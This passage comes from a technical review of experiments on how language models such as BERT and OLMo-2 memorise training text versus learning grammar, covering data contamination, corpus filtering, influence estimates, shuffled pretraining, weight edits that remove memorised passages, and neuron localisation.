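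The experiments do not rule out analogy. A model could also succeed on unseen pairs by treating "the isometry markets" like the familiar pairs it most resembles, provided that nouns of the same grammatical number count as similar.

### Adding test answers to the training text

In a different kind of experiment, researchers add material that a model can only get right by remembering it. Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, trained BERT on part of Wikipedia mixed with labelled examples from a classification task, such as "I love it! 1", where 1 means that the sentence is positive. They included half of the test examples, with their labels, and left out the other half. After pre-training, they fine-tuned the model on the task in the usual way. This allowed them to measure two things separately:

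memorisation = accuracy at filling in the labels of seen examples − accuracy for unseen examples

exploitation = accuracy of the fine-tuned model on seen examples − accuracy on unseen examples

Memorisation and exploitation both grew with the number of copies of each example. In a task with five possible labels, 200 copies among 60 million tokens of Wikipedia gave about 60 percentage points of memorisation and almost 40 of exploitation. With 100 copies among 600 million tokens, memorisation was 15 points and exploitation less than one, so BERT had stored some of the labels but made almost no use of them in the task.

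The timing of the copies also mattered. When they came in the first third of training, exploitation reached 17 points and was higher than memorisation, so BERT was using labels that it could not reliably fill in. When they came in the last third, memorisation stayed fairly high but there was no exploitation. This is partly because training takes smaller steps towards the end. With steps of constant size, both measures rose for late copies.

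These results complicate the argument from PreCog, the score that Ranaldi's team based on how well BERT restores the words of a sentence. Magar and Schwartz show that BERT can restore a memorised label without benefiting from it, and can benefit from a label it restores poorly. A restoration test can therefore overstate or understate how much memory contributes to performance.

The number of copies was also far higher than for most real text. BERT hides about 15% of tokens, so with 100 copies it had to predict each label about 15 times. The original BERT went over a much larger body of text forty times, so it had to predict each word in an unrepeated sentence about six times on average. However, the effect may depend on model size. As Magar and Schwartz added more of Wikipedia, exploitation shrank in BERT-base but grew in BERT-large, to between 2 and 4 points.

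They also found signs that using remembered answers conflicts with generalising. Fine-tuning results depend on the random seed, and two of the three seeds that led to the most use of remembered answers were also among the three with the worst results on unseen examples.

### Deleting a construction

If a model learns grammar only by storing examples, it should fail on any construction that researchers delete from its training text. Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models can Generalize*. They made fifteen versions of a text of about 3 million Wikipedia sentences, each with a different deletion, and cut them all to the same number of sentences to keep the comparison fair. On each version, they trained five transformers with 67 million weights and five LSTMs, an older type of network.

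One filter removed all sentences whose subject contains a prepositional phrase, such as "A sketch of lights doesn't appear". These sentences made up 18.5% of the text. The remaining text still contains such phrases in objects, as well as simple subjects that agree with their verbs, so a model trained on it could work out the missing case by combining the two. Remembered fragments would help little, because "lights" right before the verb makes the wrong form, "don't", more likely. The transformers' accuracy fell from 82% to 74%, compared with 50% for guessing.

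Other filters removed only sentences that used particular words in a construction. For example, one deleted every sentence whose subject was a noun from the agreement tests. The models could still learn from other contexts whether these nouns were singular or plural. The models' accuracy fell by 6.4 percentage points on average. Like Wei's BERT, they could mostly apply agreement to subjects they had not seen with any verb.

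Across the tests the filters targeted, the transformers' average accuracy fell by 4.6 points, from about 73% to 69%. The largest loss was for words such as "ever" after "only", as in "Only Bill would ever complain", where accuracy in one test fell by 29 points. LSTMs lost only 7 points on that test but 23 on subjects with prepositional phrases, so how much a model depends on direct examples varies with both its design and the construction.

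The small average loss understates the effect of the deleted sentences for two reasons. The models did poorly on some of the tests even with the full text, so their accuracy on those tests could not fall much. Accuracy also doesn't measure how strongly a model prefers the grammatical sentence. In one test, the models had to choose between "Tara thinks that she sounded like Wayne" and the same sentence with "herself" in place of "she". They chose correctly every time with or without direct examples in the training text, but removing those examples weakened their preference, shrinking the average gap in log probability between the two sentences from 8.3 to less than 5.

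Patil and colleagues conclude that memorisation alone cannot explain the models' success. Their argument is convincing for memorised examples of the constructions themselves, as long as the automatic parser behind the filters found nearly all of them. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) also describes the effect of direct examples as limited and varying with the construction and model. Deleting them sometimes seemed to help the models, perhaps because they are complex sentences and the remaining text was easier to learn from.

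### A beautiful five days

Rare constructions are a harder case because a model has few examples to generalise from even before researchers delete any. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, studied phrases like "a beautiful five days", in which "a" comes before a plural noun. They trained language models on a 100-million-word corpus, in which they found 2,448 such phrases, about one in every 5,000 utterances.

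For each of 2,027 new test phrases, the model had to score the correct version above four faulty ones: "a five beautiful days", "beautiful five days", "a five days" and "a beautiful days". Guessing would succeed 6.25% of the time. Models trained on the full text succeeded on about 70% of the test phrases, and models trained without any of the 2,448 phrases still reached 47%. Simple models that only counted sequences of two or four words succeeded on none of them.

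Misra and Mahowald tested whether examples they had failed to delete could have taught the models the construction. They replaced 300 of the phrases with an ungrammatical order, such as "ninety whopping a pages", and deleted the rest. If a few hundred examples were enough to teach a construction, the models should have learned this order, but the replacement made almost no difference. Even models that saw the ungrammatical order in place of all 2,448 phrases learned it less well (37%) than other models learned the real construction without seeing it.

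The models therefore had to be learning from something else in the text. In further training runs, Misra and Mahowald deleted related material along with the phrases. Removing cases that treat a plural measure as a single unit, such as "a few days" or "five miles is a long way", clearly worsened the models' scores for the unseen construction. Removing either phrases like "the usual forty dollars" or a large random part of the text had almost no effect.

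One of the most important influences was a more superficial frequency pattern. In ordinary text, an adjective is about 15 times as likely as a number to follow "a" or "an", which by itself favours "a beautiful five days" over "a five beautiful days". When the researchers removed sentences until adjectives and numbers were equally common in that position, the scores fell substantially, including those of the simple models that count word sequences. So the models used both a grammatical parallel and this frequency pattern, which requires no grammar beyond word classes.

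Among models that did see the construction, those trained on more varied examples usually gave higher scores to new phrases. Misra and Mahowald tested this by splitting the 2,448 phrases into a half with many different words and a half that repeated the same words. A model that mainly stored phrases would also benefit from variety, because a new phrase would be more likely to resemble a stored one. But if all the phrases were missing from its training text, it could draw only on other constructions that it treated as similar.

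### The sentences behind a grammatical preference

Deleting a construction shows that a model can learn it from other sentences, but not which ones. In October 2026, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, looked for these sentences directly, using Patil's text, model design and fifteen filters. Their method starts from an estimate of how much each training sentence contributed to a grammatical preference:

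influence of sentence i ≈ (1/N) qᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

gᵢ is the gradient of the training loss for sentence i, which describes how a training step on that sentence would move each weight. q is the gradient of a score for the model's errors on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. N is the number of training sentences, and H⁻¹ corrects for how sharply the loss curves in different directions. A sentence is influential if training on it moves the weights in a direction that also improves the model's preference for grammatical sentences. The formula compares gradients, as does the kernel that Domingos derived.

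For each construction, the team ranked all 2.4 million training sentences by a normalised version of this score. They set aside direct examples, then retrained the model without the 60,000 most influential sentences that remained, about 2.5% of the text. As a control, they removed 60,000 random sentences of the same length and with similarly common words. Removing the influential sentences reduced accuracy more than removing the random ones for all fifteen constructions and in all five models they started from. The additional loss ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of 12.

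Removing a construction's influential sentences lowered accuracy on that construction by a median of 11.4 points, but on other constructions by only 0.3, so the sentences were not just good training material in general. Two constructions from the same category, such as two kinds of agreement, shared an average of 11.7% of their influential sentences, compared with 5.8% for constructions from different categories. The two constructions with quantifiers (expressions such as "many" or "at least") shared only 5.0%, despite being in the same category.

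Dai and colleagues then examined what the influential sentences had in common with the tests. One test pair was "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves" and the same sentence ending in "itself". An influential training sentence for this construction was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves." It is not a direct example, because it has no relative clause, but "themselves" does refer back to its subject. In the eleven constructions where they could make the comparison, influential sentences met the structural conditions of the filter at 1.3 to 62 times the rate of random ones, with a median of 4.7. Their vocabulary overlap with the tests was only 1.15 to 1.33 times that of random sentences. Removing sentences chosen purely for shared vocabulary did less damage.

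In theory, any trained network's weights are a sum of contributions from its training sentences, so the dispute about stored examples depends on which sentences contribute to which predictions. In these models, the sentences that support a grammatical preference resemble the test sentences more in structure than in vocabulary. A model that stored fragments and matched them word by word would show the opposite pattern.

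However, the vocabulary measure counts overlap with all the words in the tests, so it gives little weight to a single shared word such as "themselves", even though that word could matter a great deal. The conditions for structural similarity also come from the filters, which define structure fairly crudely.

The method also showed that a good score on a grammar test can depend on a small part of the training text, even if the model has not memorised any example of the construction. The models scored 82% on one of the tests with "only", but lost 42 points more than the control when the team removed the influential sentences. In general, the worse a model was at a construction to begin with, the more it lost (a rank correlation of −0.78).

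### Training on shuffled sentences

The experiments so far remove selected sentences. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) instead shuffled the words within every sentence so that none kept its place. "The dogs near the gate bark" might become "gate the bark dogs the near". They then trained RoBERTa, an encoder closely related to BERT, on books and Wikipedia altered in this way. In milder versions, they kept groups of two, three or four neighbouring words together.

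They also trained several models for comparison. One learned from sentences of unrelated words, drawn at random according to their frequency. Another read normal text without information about word positions, and a third had no pre-training. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on ordinary, unshuffled examples.

The table shows results on four tasks. The PAWS task is to decide whether two sentences that share most of their words, but may order them differently, have the same meaning. An example is "flights from Rome to Paris" and "flights from Paris to Rome". The task in MNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, in QNLI whether a sentence answers a question, and in CoLA whether a sentence is grammatical. The CoLA score is a correlation with human judgements, multiplied by 100, and the others are percentages of correct answers.

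| Pre-training | PAWS | MNLI | QNLI | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal text | 94.5 | 86.1 | 92.5 | 52.5 |
| Shuffled, groups of four words intact | 94.3 | 83.8 | 91.7 | 35.3 |
| Shuffled, single words | 89.7 | 82.6 | 89.1 | 31.1 |
| Normal text, no position information | 57.2 | 63.4 | 77.6 | 2.4 |
| Random words | 58.6 | 71.9 | 66.9 | 0.9 |
| None | 56.6 | 65.7 | 62.2 | 8.1 |

The model trained on fully shuffled sentences scored only 3.3 points lower than the one trained on normal text, averaged across the tasks excluding CoLA. Sinha and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit of pre-training comes from learning which words occur together in sentences, not grammar. They add that the tasks may not require much grammar. CoLA, which tests grammar most directly, showed a larger drop, but its results varied so much between runs that the size of the drop is uncertain.

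The shuffled-text model did well on PAWS, which requires using word order. Sinha and colleagues favour the explanation that it learned to do this from the normal sentences it saw during fine-tuning. The model without position information could not learn this, and it scored hardly better than a model with no pre-training. In 2022, Abdou and others argued that some information about word order survives the shuffling. It may survive in words that the tokeniser splits into several pieces, since shuffling whole words may leave the pieces in order. Papadimitriou and others argued the same year that BERT does use word order in sentences where it matters.

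When Sinha's team tested the models' predictions directly, without training a probe, the shuffled-text models did worse than the normal one at tasks that depend on syntax. But when they trained probes for syntax on the models' activations, the shuffled-text models sometimes came close to the normal one. This is a further reason to doubt that a successful probe shows knowledge of sentence structure. Even in a shuffled sentence, "dogs" tends to occur with "the" and "bark", which is enough to tell that it is a noun.

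The shuffling experiment is usually read as evidence against the importance of grammar, and it counts equally against the view that BERT relies on stored phrases. Shuffling single words breaks up almost every phrase in the training text. A model could still memorise the scrambled sentences, but they would not help it recognise normal phrases later. Since the scores fell so little, neither syntax nor stored phrases can account for most of RoBERTa's success on these tasks. Knowledge of which words occur together explains this success better, and that knowledge is a kind of item-specific memory.

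Researchers could use the same technique as a control for the comparison of BERT models in different languages, by training Italian, Spanish and Turkish models on shuffled text and comparing their weights again. Most of the syntactic features in that study concern word order. If languages with similar word order still had models with similar weights, the models could hardly have learned this similarity from the order of words in the text.

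### Training first on material without words

The models in the experiments above all learned from real words. Another approach is to train a model first on material that has structure but no words, then test whether this helps it learn a language. As Sinha and colleagues mention, Papadimitriou and Jurafsky found in 2020 that training LSTMs on music or computer code first made them better at modelling human language.

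In September 2026, Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026), in *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, extended this to transformers and measured what happened to the weights. They first trained GPT-2-type text generators on one of several kinds of sequences:

- sentences from an artificial grammar, based on the phrase structure of English newspaper text but with meaningless numbers in place of words
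- cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule
- piano music
- protein sequences
- random numbers

Then they trained each model on English, Dutch and Chinese text. Before this second stage, they reset the table that gives each token its starting list, so the models could not carry over anything about individual symbols. For each attention matrix, they measured how far the weights moved during a stage of training:

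δ = ‖W_after − W_before‖ / ‖W_before‖

A δ of 0.3, for example, means that the total change is 30% as large as the original matrix. They averaged δ over the query, key, value and attention output matrices of each layer. The measure compares a network with an earlier version of itself, so it avoids the problem of differing unit order that arises when researchers compare separately trained models.

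Attention weights changed less during language training in models first trained on the artificial grammar, piano music or simple cellular automata with 16 possible states than in models that started from random weights. Training first on proteins or random numbers did not reduce the change. Across the different kinds of data, smaller changes correlated strongly with better next-token prediction (0.96). The best of the models first trained on other data needed only about 60% as many training tokens, counting both stages, to match a model trained on language alone.

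A model trained only on meaningless numbers or piano notes cannot have memorised any English, Dutch or Chinese sentence, or learned which words go together. If its attention matrices are still a better starting point for learning language, they must contain something more general, such as ways of linking elements that are far apart in a sequence. The matrices also changed less during language training, which suggests that they kept some of what they started with. At least part of what a language model's attention weights hold may therefore be neither memorised text nor knowledge of particular words.

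A small shift could simply reflect larger weights, because δ is relative to the size of the matrix. If the first stage of training makes the weights larger, the same absolute change in the second stage gives a lower δ. Training on more complex cellular automata, with 256 states, provides a partial check. It changed the weights a great deal in the first stage, but they still shifted as much during language learning as they did from a random start. A large change in the first stage is therefore not enough to produce a small shift in the second. Reporting the absolute changes as well would show whether larger weights explain the small shift.

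It is less clear that the general knowledge the models gained from the artificial material is syntactic. None of that material reliably improved results on the language tests. Even on syntax tests in the three languages, scores rose by at most two percentage points. Veitsman and colleagues note that an earlier study by Hu and others, who trained models on formal languages first, also reported limited gains on BLiMP. The tests may be too coarse to detect small differences, or the models may have learned patterns that help them predict the next token without making their grammar more accurate.

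The artificial grammar also did no better than piano music, although its rules came from English phrase structure. Using English Wikipedia in the first stage instead led to the smallest later shift and much better predictions. Much of what the attention weights learn from language is therefore absent from music and abstract phrase structure. It could be knowledge of words, or the part of grammar that depends on them, such as which nouns are plural and which verbs take an object.

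## Finding and removing memorised text and grammar in the weights

Retraining shows what a model can learn from a given text, but not how its weights store what it learned. To study that, researchers can change a trained model's weights directly. If memorised passages and grammar depend on different parts of a weight matrix, researchers should be able to delete the passages and keep the grammar. If they depend on the same parts, removing one should damage the other.

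### Deleting the directions that few inputs use

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, edited six weight matrices in OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data, and removed most of the verbatim memory they tested. They chose what to delete by curvature, or how sharply the loss rises as the weights move from their trained values in a given direction. Exact recitation depends on precise weights, so a small shift in the wrong direction can break it. Consistent with this, earlier studies had linked memorised examples to high curvature.

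Averaging over many texts reverses this. Suppose a thousand passages rely on one shared direction, which has a curvature of 1 for each of them. Each passage also has a private direction, with a curvature of 100 for that passage and 0 for the others. Averaged over all the passages, the shared direction still has a curvature of 1, but each private direction has only 0.1. Curvature measured this way is never negative, so strictly speaking averaging dilutes the private directions, though Merullo's team describe them as largely cancelling.

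Calculating the curvature for every pair of weights would be impractical, so the team used an approximation called K-FAC. If x is the input to a matrix and g is the gradient of the loss at its output, the gradient for the matrix itself is g xᵀ, which apart from sign and size is the outer product in the dual form. For a component u vᵀ, where u and v have length 1, K-FAC estimates the curvature as

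curvature(u vᵀ) ≈ average of (u · g)² × average of (v · x)²

A component scores highly if inputs often contain the direction v and predictions are often sensitive to the direction u. The edit then has four steps:

1. Run about 20 million tokens of text through the model and record x and g for each matrix.
2. Find the independent directions in which the inputs and the gradients vary, and how strong each one is.
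3. Rewrite the matrix as a sum of components u vᵀ and rank them by estimated curvature.
4. Keep the highest-ranking components until they account for 60% of the total curvature, and delete the rest.

The team edited two of the three feed-forward matrices in each of layers 23 to 25 of the 32-layer model. They then tested it on passages from its training data that the unedited model could continue word for word for 48 tokens. They had used similar passages to choose the layers, so they also tested whether the edited model could supply the last eight tokens of famous historical quotations.

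They compared the edit with two others. BalancedSubnet uses a list of memorised passages to learn which individual weights to switch off. The other, a simpler edit based on singular values, deletes the directions in which a matrix stretches its input least. The table shows the percentage of passages each model reproduced exactly and its perplexity on other text.

| Model | Training passages | Quotations | Perplexity |
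|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.9 | 99.9 | 19.0 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4 | 16.1 | 22.8 |
| Singular-value edit | 3.0 | 17.5 | 22.5 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0 | 60.0 | 23.6 |

BalancedSubnet mostly suppressed the kind of passage it was trained on. The other two edits also worked on the quotations, so they must have removed something that many memorised texts have in common. The simple edit did almost as well as the one based on curvature, which suggests that the exact way of ranking directions matters little in this model. The difference was larger in a version with 1 billion weights, which still recited 27.7% of the quotations after the curvature edit and 39.6% after the simple one.

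The edit affected other abilities unequally. The model kept 95 to 106% of its original scores on logical reasoning and 93 to 99% on questions that came with a source text. It kept 74 to 86% on factual questions without a source, and only 66 to 74% on arithmetic. In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

The effect on facts also depended on how common they were. Accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78%, but accuracy on the largest cities of countries hardly changed. In a few sample prompts, the edited model could still continue the preamble to the US Constitution, but not "Double, double toil and trouble" from *Macbeth*. This is expected, because the method keeps whatever many inputs use. It can therefore keep a very famous text even though the text is memorised, and it might delete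 a grammatical pattern that is rare.

### The missing test of grammar

Merullo and colleagues did not measure grammar directly. Their closest test was "hyperbaton", a set of 250 questions in which the model must name which of two sentences has its adjectives in the usual order. After the curvature edit, accuracy fell from 77.2% to 72.8%, or eleven fewer correct answers. Naming the right option is also a different skill from giving the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

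The rise in perplexity means that the edited model needs about 0.26 more bits to encode each token. Lost facts, lost set phrases and weaker grammar could all contribute, and the figure does not separate their effects. High reasoning scores don't rule out weaker grammar either. In earlier work cited by the team, deleting directions from a matrix made models leave out function words without affecting benchmark scores. The team saw odd text of this kind in two outputs after the singular-value edit and in none after the curvature edit.

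Merullo's team also did not study BERT. K-FAC should work for masked language modelling too, where the model predicts hidden tokens instead of next tokens. But the team edited only feed-forward matrices, and in Ruzzetti's study, value and attention output matrices were the ones whose similarity followed syntax most closely. A test of BERT would need to cover both the feed-forward matrices and these attention matrices.

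The nonsensical agreement sentences that Wei's team built would suit this test. If BERT has an agreement mechanism that many inputs use, its accuracy with common verbs should survive the edit. Accuracy with rare verbs could still fall, because few inputs use what BERT has learned about whether those forms are singular or plural. Deleting the same number of components at random would show how much of any loss in accuracy came from general damage to the model.

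### How memorised text uses general ability

Memorised text may not have a separate place in the weights, even if an edit can remove it. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) argue that models reconstruct memorised passages largely with the abilities they use for all language. They continued training Pythia language models on the original data, but inserted new passages at controlled intervals. They also trained a second copy of each model on the same data without the insertions. The passages came from web pages published after the original data was collected, and each also had a version with its tokens in random order.

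In all but one comparison, the models memorised longer stretches of the natural passages than of the shuffled ones. After seeing a passage once, a model with 6.9 billion weights could reproduce at most about 12 tokens of a natural passage and about 5 of a shuffled one. If a model stored text under unusual combinations of tokens, the shuffled passages should have been at least as easy to memorise.

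The researchers then tested how much of a recitation depends on the prompt that triggers it. They replaced the model's activations at one token of the prompt with activations from random text and checked whether the next memorised token changed. Only some of the tokens depended on the prompt in this way, and the model produced the others by ordinary prediction, as it would in a new sentence. Many apparent memories of rare text had a similar explanation, since 54% of the rarely repeated sequences that the model seemed to have memorised followed a template whose variable parts were usually already in the prompt.

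In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) examined a simpler case in which memorising the data and following the rule give different answers. They trained small language models to add four-digit numbers, with wrong answers for 5% of the training problems. A model can fit those wrong answers only by memorising them. In a second task, the models had to combine two facts about invented people, such as who Adam's mentor is and whom that mentor has a crush on.

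The models memorised the wrong answers but still solved new problems almost perfectly. They also computed the correct answers to the problems they got wrong. In the addition model, predictions read from an intermediate layer had the correct first digit for about half of these problems and the memorised digit for about 10%. The predictions changed to the memorised digit in the last layer.

In the task with two facts, the team traced which components contributed to each kind of answer. The components behind correct answers to new questions appeared to be a subset of those behind memorised wrong answers. The model also used Adam's mentor as an intermediate step in recalling a wrong answer, although it could have linked the question directly to the answer. Removing the mentor's identity from the activations made the model substantially worse at recalling the wrong answers.

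In these experiments, memorised answers depended on small adjustments to a general mechanism that worked without them. One neuron in the addition model responded strongly to most sums within certain ranges, but memorisation suppressed it for a single problem, 3536 + 4028, which the training data wrongly gave as 6108. The neuron's activation for that problem fell from 2.07 to 0.18. When the researchers restored a layer's activations to their values before memorisation, the model recalled far fewer wrong answers and remained highly accurate on new problems.

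Merullo's team found a similar effect in image classifiers that had learned wrong labels for 10% of their training images. The curvature edit reduced the share of memorised labels from 81.6% to 3.5% and raised accuracy on new images from 67.0% to 71.7%. After the edit, the models gave the true label for two thirds of the mislabelled images.

Memorised text may be harder to remove when it fits the general patterns the model has learned, as most sentences fit the rules of grammar. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, trained language models on 20,000 simple children's stories. In one version they added 100 ordinary stories, each repeated 128 times. In another, the repeated stories had strings of random tokens attached. They then used two existing methods to find and switch off the neurons responsible for the repeated material. Both methods damaged the model's general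 predictions more when the repeated material was ordinary stories. One method removed the random strings very effectively but the ordinary stories poorly.

They also prove, for a simplified linear model, that gradient descent does not settle on a solution that keeps memorised items separate from general features. This is because it is biased towards weights that are small overall, and reusing existing features increases the weights less than building new ones.

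The two edits are hard to compare. Ghosal's team switched off whole neurons, while Merullo's team deleted directions that run across many neurons, which is more selective if one neuron contributes to several functions. Merullo's edit also left more of the quotations intact than of the training passages, which included boilerplate and lists of numbers. That agrees with Ghosal's result, but the quotations had shorter endings, and Merullo's team did not use them to choose the layers.

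The edit was also less complete than it appears from the recitation scores. Afterwards, the model could still reproduce about 6.6 tokens of a memorised passage on average, and 13.3 when the researchers changed the position of the prompt. The same change raised the average from 19 to 35 tokens for one of two older methods that Huang's team had tested, and from 23 to 36 for the other.

Ruzzetti's team worried that comparing the weights of BERT models in different languages might amount to comparing their training texts. Huang's results suggest that models store sentences with the help of their grammar. If so, the stored text cannot simply be a copy kept separate from the grammar in the weights. A resemblance between two matrices could then come from general features that models use both to recite text and to handle new sentences.

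### Training a model to keep memories apart

Ghosal's team also tried to prevent the mixing during training. They first divided the neurons in each feed-forward layer into a memory group, whose weights only repeated text could change, and a general group, whose weights only other text could change. The model's general predictions became worse because the general neurons learned nothing from the repeated stories. Switching off the memory neurons then made the predictions worse still, because the two groups had adapted to each other during training.

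Their second method, memorization sinks, divides the neurons in each feed-forward layer into a shared set, which all text trains, and a pool of sinks. In the first experiments, 70% of the neurons were shared. Each training text has an identifying number that determines which sinks are active, so a repeated text always uses the same ones. After training, the researchers switch off the whole pool.

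The method relies on general patterns and memorised text accumulating in different neurons. Many texts reinforce a general pattern, so the shared neurons retain it. Anything learned from only one text tends to fade from the shared neurons as training on other texts changes their weights, and the model has to learn it again when the text is repeated. The sinks for that text change less often between repetitions, so the memory builds up there. The shared neurons then have less left to learn from each repetition.

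Switching off the sinks raised the loss on repeated stories from almost zero to about 66% of its level in a model that had not memorised them. In larger tests, with up to 1.7 billion weights and 2 billion tokens of mostly web text, the method closed at least half the gap between the loss on repeated stories and the loss on new ones. General predictions were about as good as after normal training. The sinks still worked when 10% of the repeated texts had inconsistent identifying numbers, but they worked much less well when 50% did.

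A network can therefore keep much of its verbatim memory apart from its general ability if it is trained to do so. The released BERT models were not trained this way, so the result does not show how much of their weights stores text. But BERT's training repeats every sentence, so the same method could be tried on it. Researchers could train BERT models for several languages with sinks, switch the sinks off, then test the models' grammar and measure how similar their shared weights are. If that similarity still followed syntax, memorised passages would be a less likely explanation for it, though still a possible one, since the sinks capture only part of what a model memorises.

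### Disagreement over where memories are

Research has not shown that memorised text is confined to the first or last layers, so it may account for the similarities that Ruzzetti's team found in the middle layers. Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, review studies that disagree about where models store memories. Work on image classifiers mostly located them in the later layers, while studies of facts in language models variously named the lower, middle and top layers. One study of BERT and GPT-2 found that the early layers retrieve facts and idioms and the later ones raise the model's confidence in them. A study of verbatim passages in the smallest GPT-Neo pointed to the lower layers, but Merullo's team got their best results from layers about three quarters of the way through OLMo-2.

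Some of the disagreement arises because studies examine different kinds of memorised content (facts, passages or labels), and some because they use different methods. Dankers and Titov cite a finding by Hase and others that how well an edit to a fact works has little to do with whether it is made in the layer where a localisation method places that fact. An edit can therefore work in a layer that does not store the fact.

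Their own experiments included BERT-base and three text generators of similar size. They fine-tuned each model on twelve classification tasks, including judging whether sentences are grammatical, and gave 15% of the training examples wrong labels. They first checked four localisation methods on models that could store the wrong labels in only two known layers. Replacing or retraining layers identified the right ones almost every time. The top-ranked layer from probing or gradients was right only a little over 60% of the time.

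They then replaced layers of a model that had memorised wrong labels with the same layers from a model trained on the correct ones. Replacing a single layer usually changed the answers for fewer than 15% of the mislabelled examples. For two tasks they examined closely in one of the text generators, they had to replace seven to ten of the twelve layers to undo the memorisation completely. Early layers generally mattered more, especially in tasks that require understanding a sentence or judging its grammar. The better a model did on new examples of a task, the later the layers in which its memorised examples switched to the wrong label (a rank correlation of 0.88 for BERT).

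Wrong labels learned in fine-tuning may behave differently from sentences seen in pre-training, but nothing in the experiments suggests that BERT's middle layers are free of memorised material. Memorisation happened gradually across the network, so the same matrices in layers 4 to 6 could hold both a syntactic pattern and memorised material.

### Neurons for facts and neurons for plurals

A more specific proposal is that BERT stores facts in a few identifiable neurons. *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) traces this idea to 2021, when Geva and others compared a feed-forward layer to a key-value memory. Each neuron in the wide middle of the layer responds to certain input patterns (its key) and then makes certain words more probable (its value). A year later, Damai Dai and others argued that a fact such as "Canada's capital is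 Ottawa" depends on two to five such neurons, mostly in BERT's top layers. They called these knowledge neurons. Setting them to zero made the right answer less probable and had little effect on other words.

The method scores each neuron by raising its activation from zero to its normal value w̄ and adding up how the probability P of the right word responds:

α = w̄ ∫₀¹ ∂P(γw̄)/∂w dγ = P(w̄) − P(0)

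The second equality follows from ordinary calculus, though Niu's team do not spell it out. It means that a neuron's score is the difference it makes to the probability. Switching off a high-scoring neuron on its own will therefore lower the probability, at least on the prompts used to select it. The test is informative because it shows how large the effect is and whether it extends to other prompts.

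Niu's team applied the method to grammar, using sentences in which "this", "that", "these" or "those" has to match a noun. In "Carl cures those horses", for example, "that" would be wrong. BERT's choice depended mainly on two neurons, one in layer 10 that contributed to both "this" and "that", and one in layer 9 that contributed to both "these" and "those". Grammatical number could therefore be traced to a few neurons as easily as a fact could.

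Switching off the neurons shifted the probabilities but seldom changed which word BERT preferred. The patterns also partly reflected how often words occur together. In further tests, edits of facts did not carry over to equivalent statements. For example, a model edited to complete "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome" should also complete "Rome is the capital of" with "Canada". Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers store tendencies to produce certain words in certain contexts, which they call "token expression patterns", and that these do not amount to knowledge.

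Localisation does not settle the dispute about BERT, because the same method finds a handful of neurons both for a memorised fact, such as the capital of Canada, and for a grammatical rule, such as the plural. One neuron that affects both "these" and "those" is some evidence of a general feature, since a list of separate word pairs would not need it. But BERT has to predict the word directly before the noun, so memorising common pairs such as "those horses" could produce a similar result. Repeating the test with invented nouns, or with adjectives before the noun, would help to distinguish these explanations. The neurons are also in later layers than the matrices whose similarity followed syntax, and may be more involved in selecting the final word than in determining whether it should be singular or plural.

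### German articles

German allows a sharper test because the same article can have several grammatical functions. An article's form depends on the noun's gender and case, and the case marks the noun's role in the sentence.

| Case | Masculine | Neuter | Feminine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominative | der | das | die |
| Accusative | den | das | die |
| Dative | dem | dem | der |
| Genitive | des | des | der |

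A model that follows the rule has to work out gender and case before choosing the article, whereas one that relies on memory could associate each article directly with the words around it. In *Understanding or Memorizing?*, Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026) looked for this difference in the weights of four encoders (GermanBERT, GBERT, ModernGBERT and the multilingual EuroBERT) and two text generators (GermanGPT-2 and a Llama model). An article depends on the noun after it, which a text generator has not yet processed, so the team gave the two generators an extra component that uses the words on both sides of the article.

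They hid articles in sentences from German Wikipedia and calculated two gradients for each, one for the correct article and one for a particular wrong article. The difference between the gradients indicates how the weights would have to change for the model to prefer the wrong article. A small network compressed the gradient for the wrong article into a single number and learned to reconstruct the difference from that number, which gave a direction in the space of all the weights. They trained one such network for each change of article between particular combinations of gender and case, such as from masculine nominative "der" to feminine nominative "die". Each network also had to learn to produce no change for any other combination.

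They then moved the model's weights slightly along each direction and recorded which articles became more probable. If the model follows a rule, a change from "der" to "die" in the masculine nominative should affect only that combination of gender and case, or extend to grammatically related ones in an orderly way. If it relies on associations with the word "der", the change should also affect the feminine dative and genitive, where "der" has a different function.

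The results were mixed, with some orderly generalisation and some spillover. One direction for GermanBERT, learned from the feminine accusative and genitive, raised the probability of "die" by 1.85 percentage points in the feminine genitive, 1.40 in the feminine dative and 0.66 in the masculine nominative. In sentences chosen to contain few clues to gender or case, the increase was 0.18 points. Most effects were far smaller, often below 0.1 points, partly because the team allowed only changes that left general language performance almost intact. Llama was the only model without spillover in the example they examined most closely.

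For each direction, the researchers also listed the thousand weights that changed most. Directions for the same pair of articles shared many of these weights, even when gender and case differed. The overlap between the two most similar directions in a group averaged 75 to 90% across the six models, depending on the articles. It was 38.9% in a control group where each direction involved a different pair of articles. Drechsel and colleagues conclude that a purely rule-based account is unlikely and that the models rely at least partly on memorised associations.

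The overlap is weaker evidence than it looks. Even a model that works out gender and case perfectly must then convert them into a word. Making "die" more probable than "der" could affect the same weights in that last step whatever the grammatical reason for the choice, so a rule-based model might also show a high overlap. Some of the spillover could arise in that step too. It would help to know which layers contain the shared weights, since a rule-based model should represent gender and case separately before the last step.

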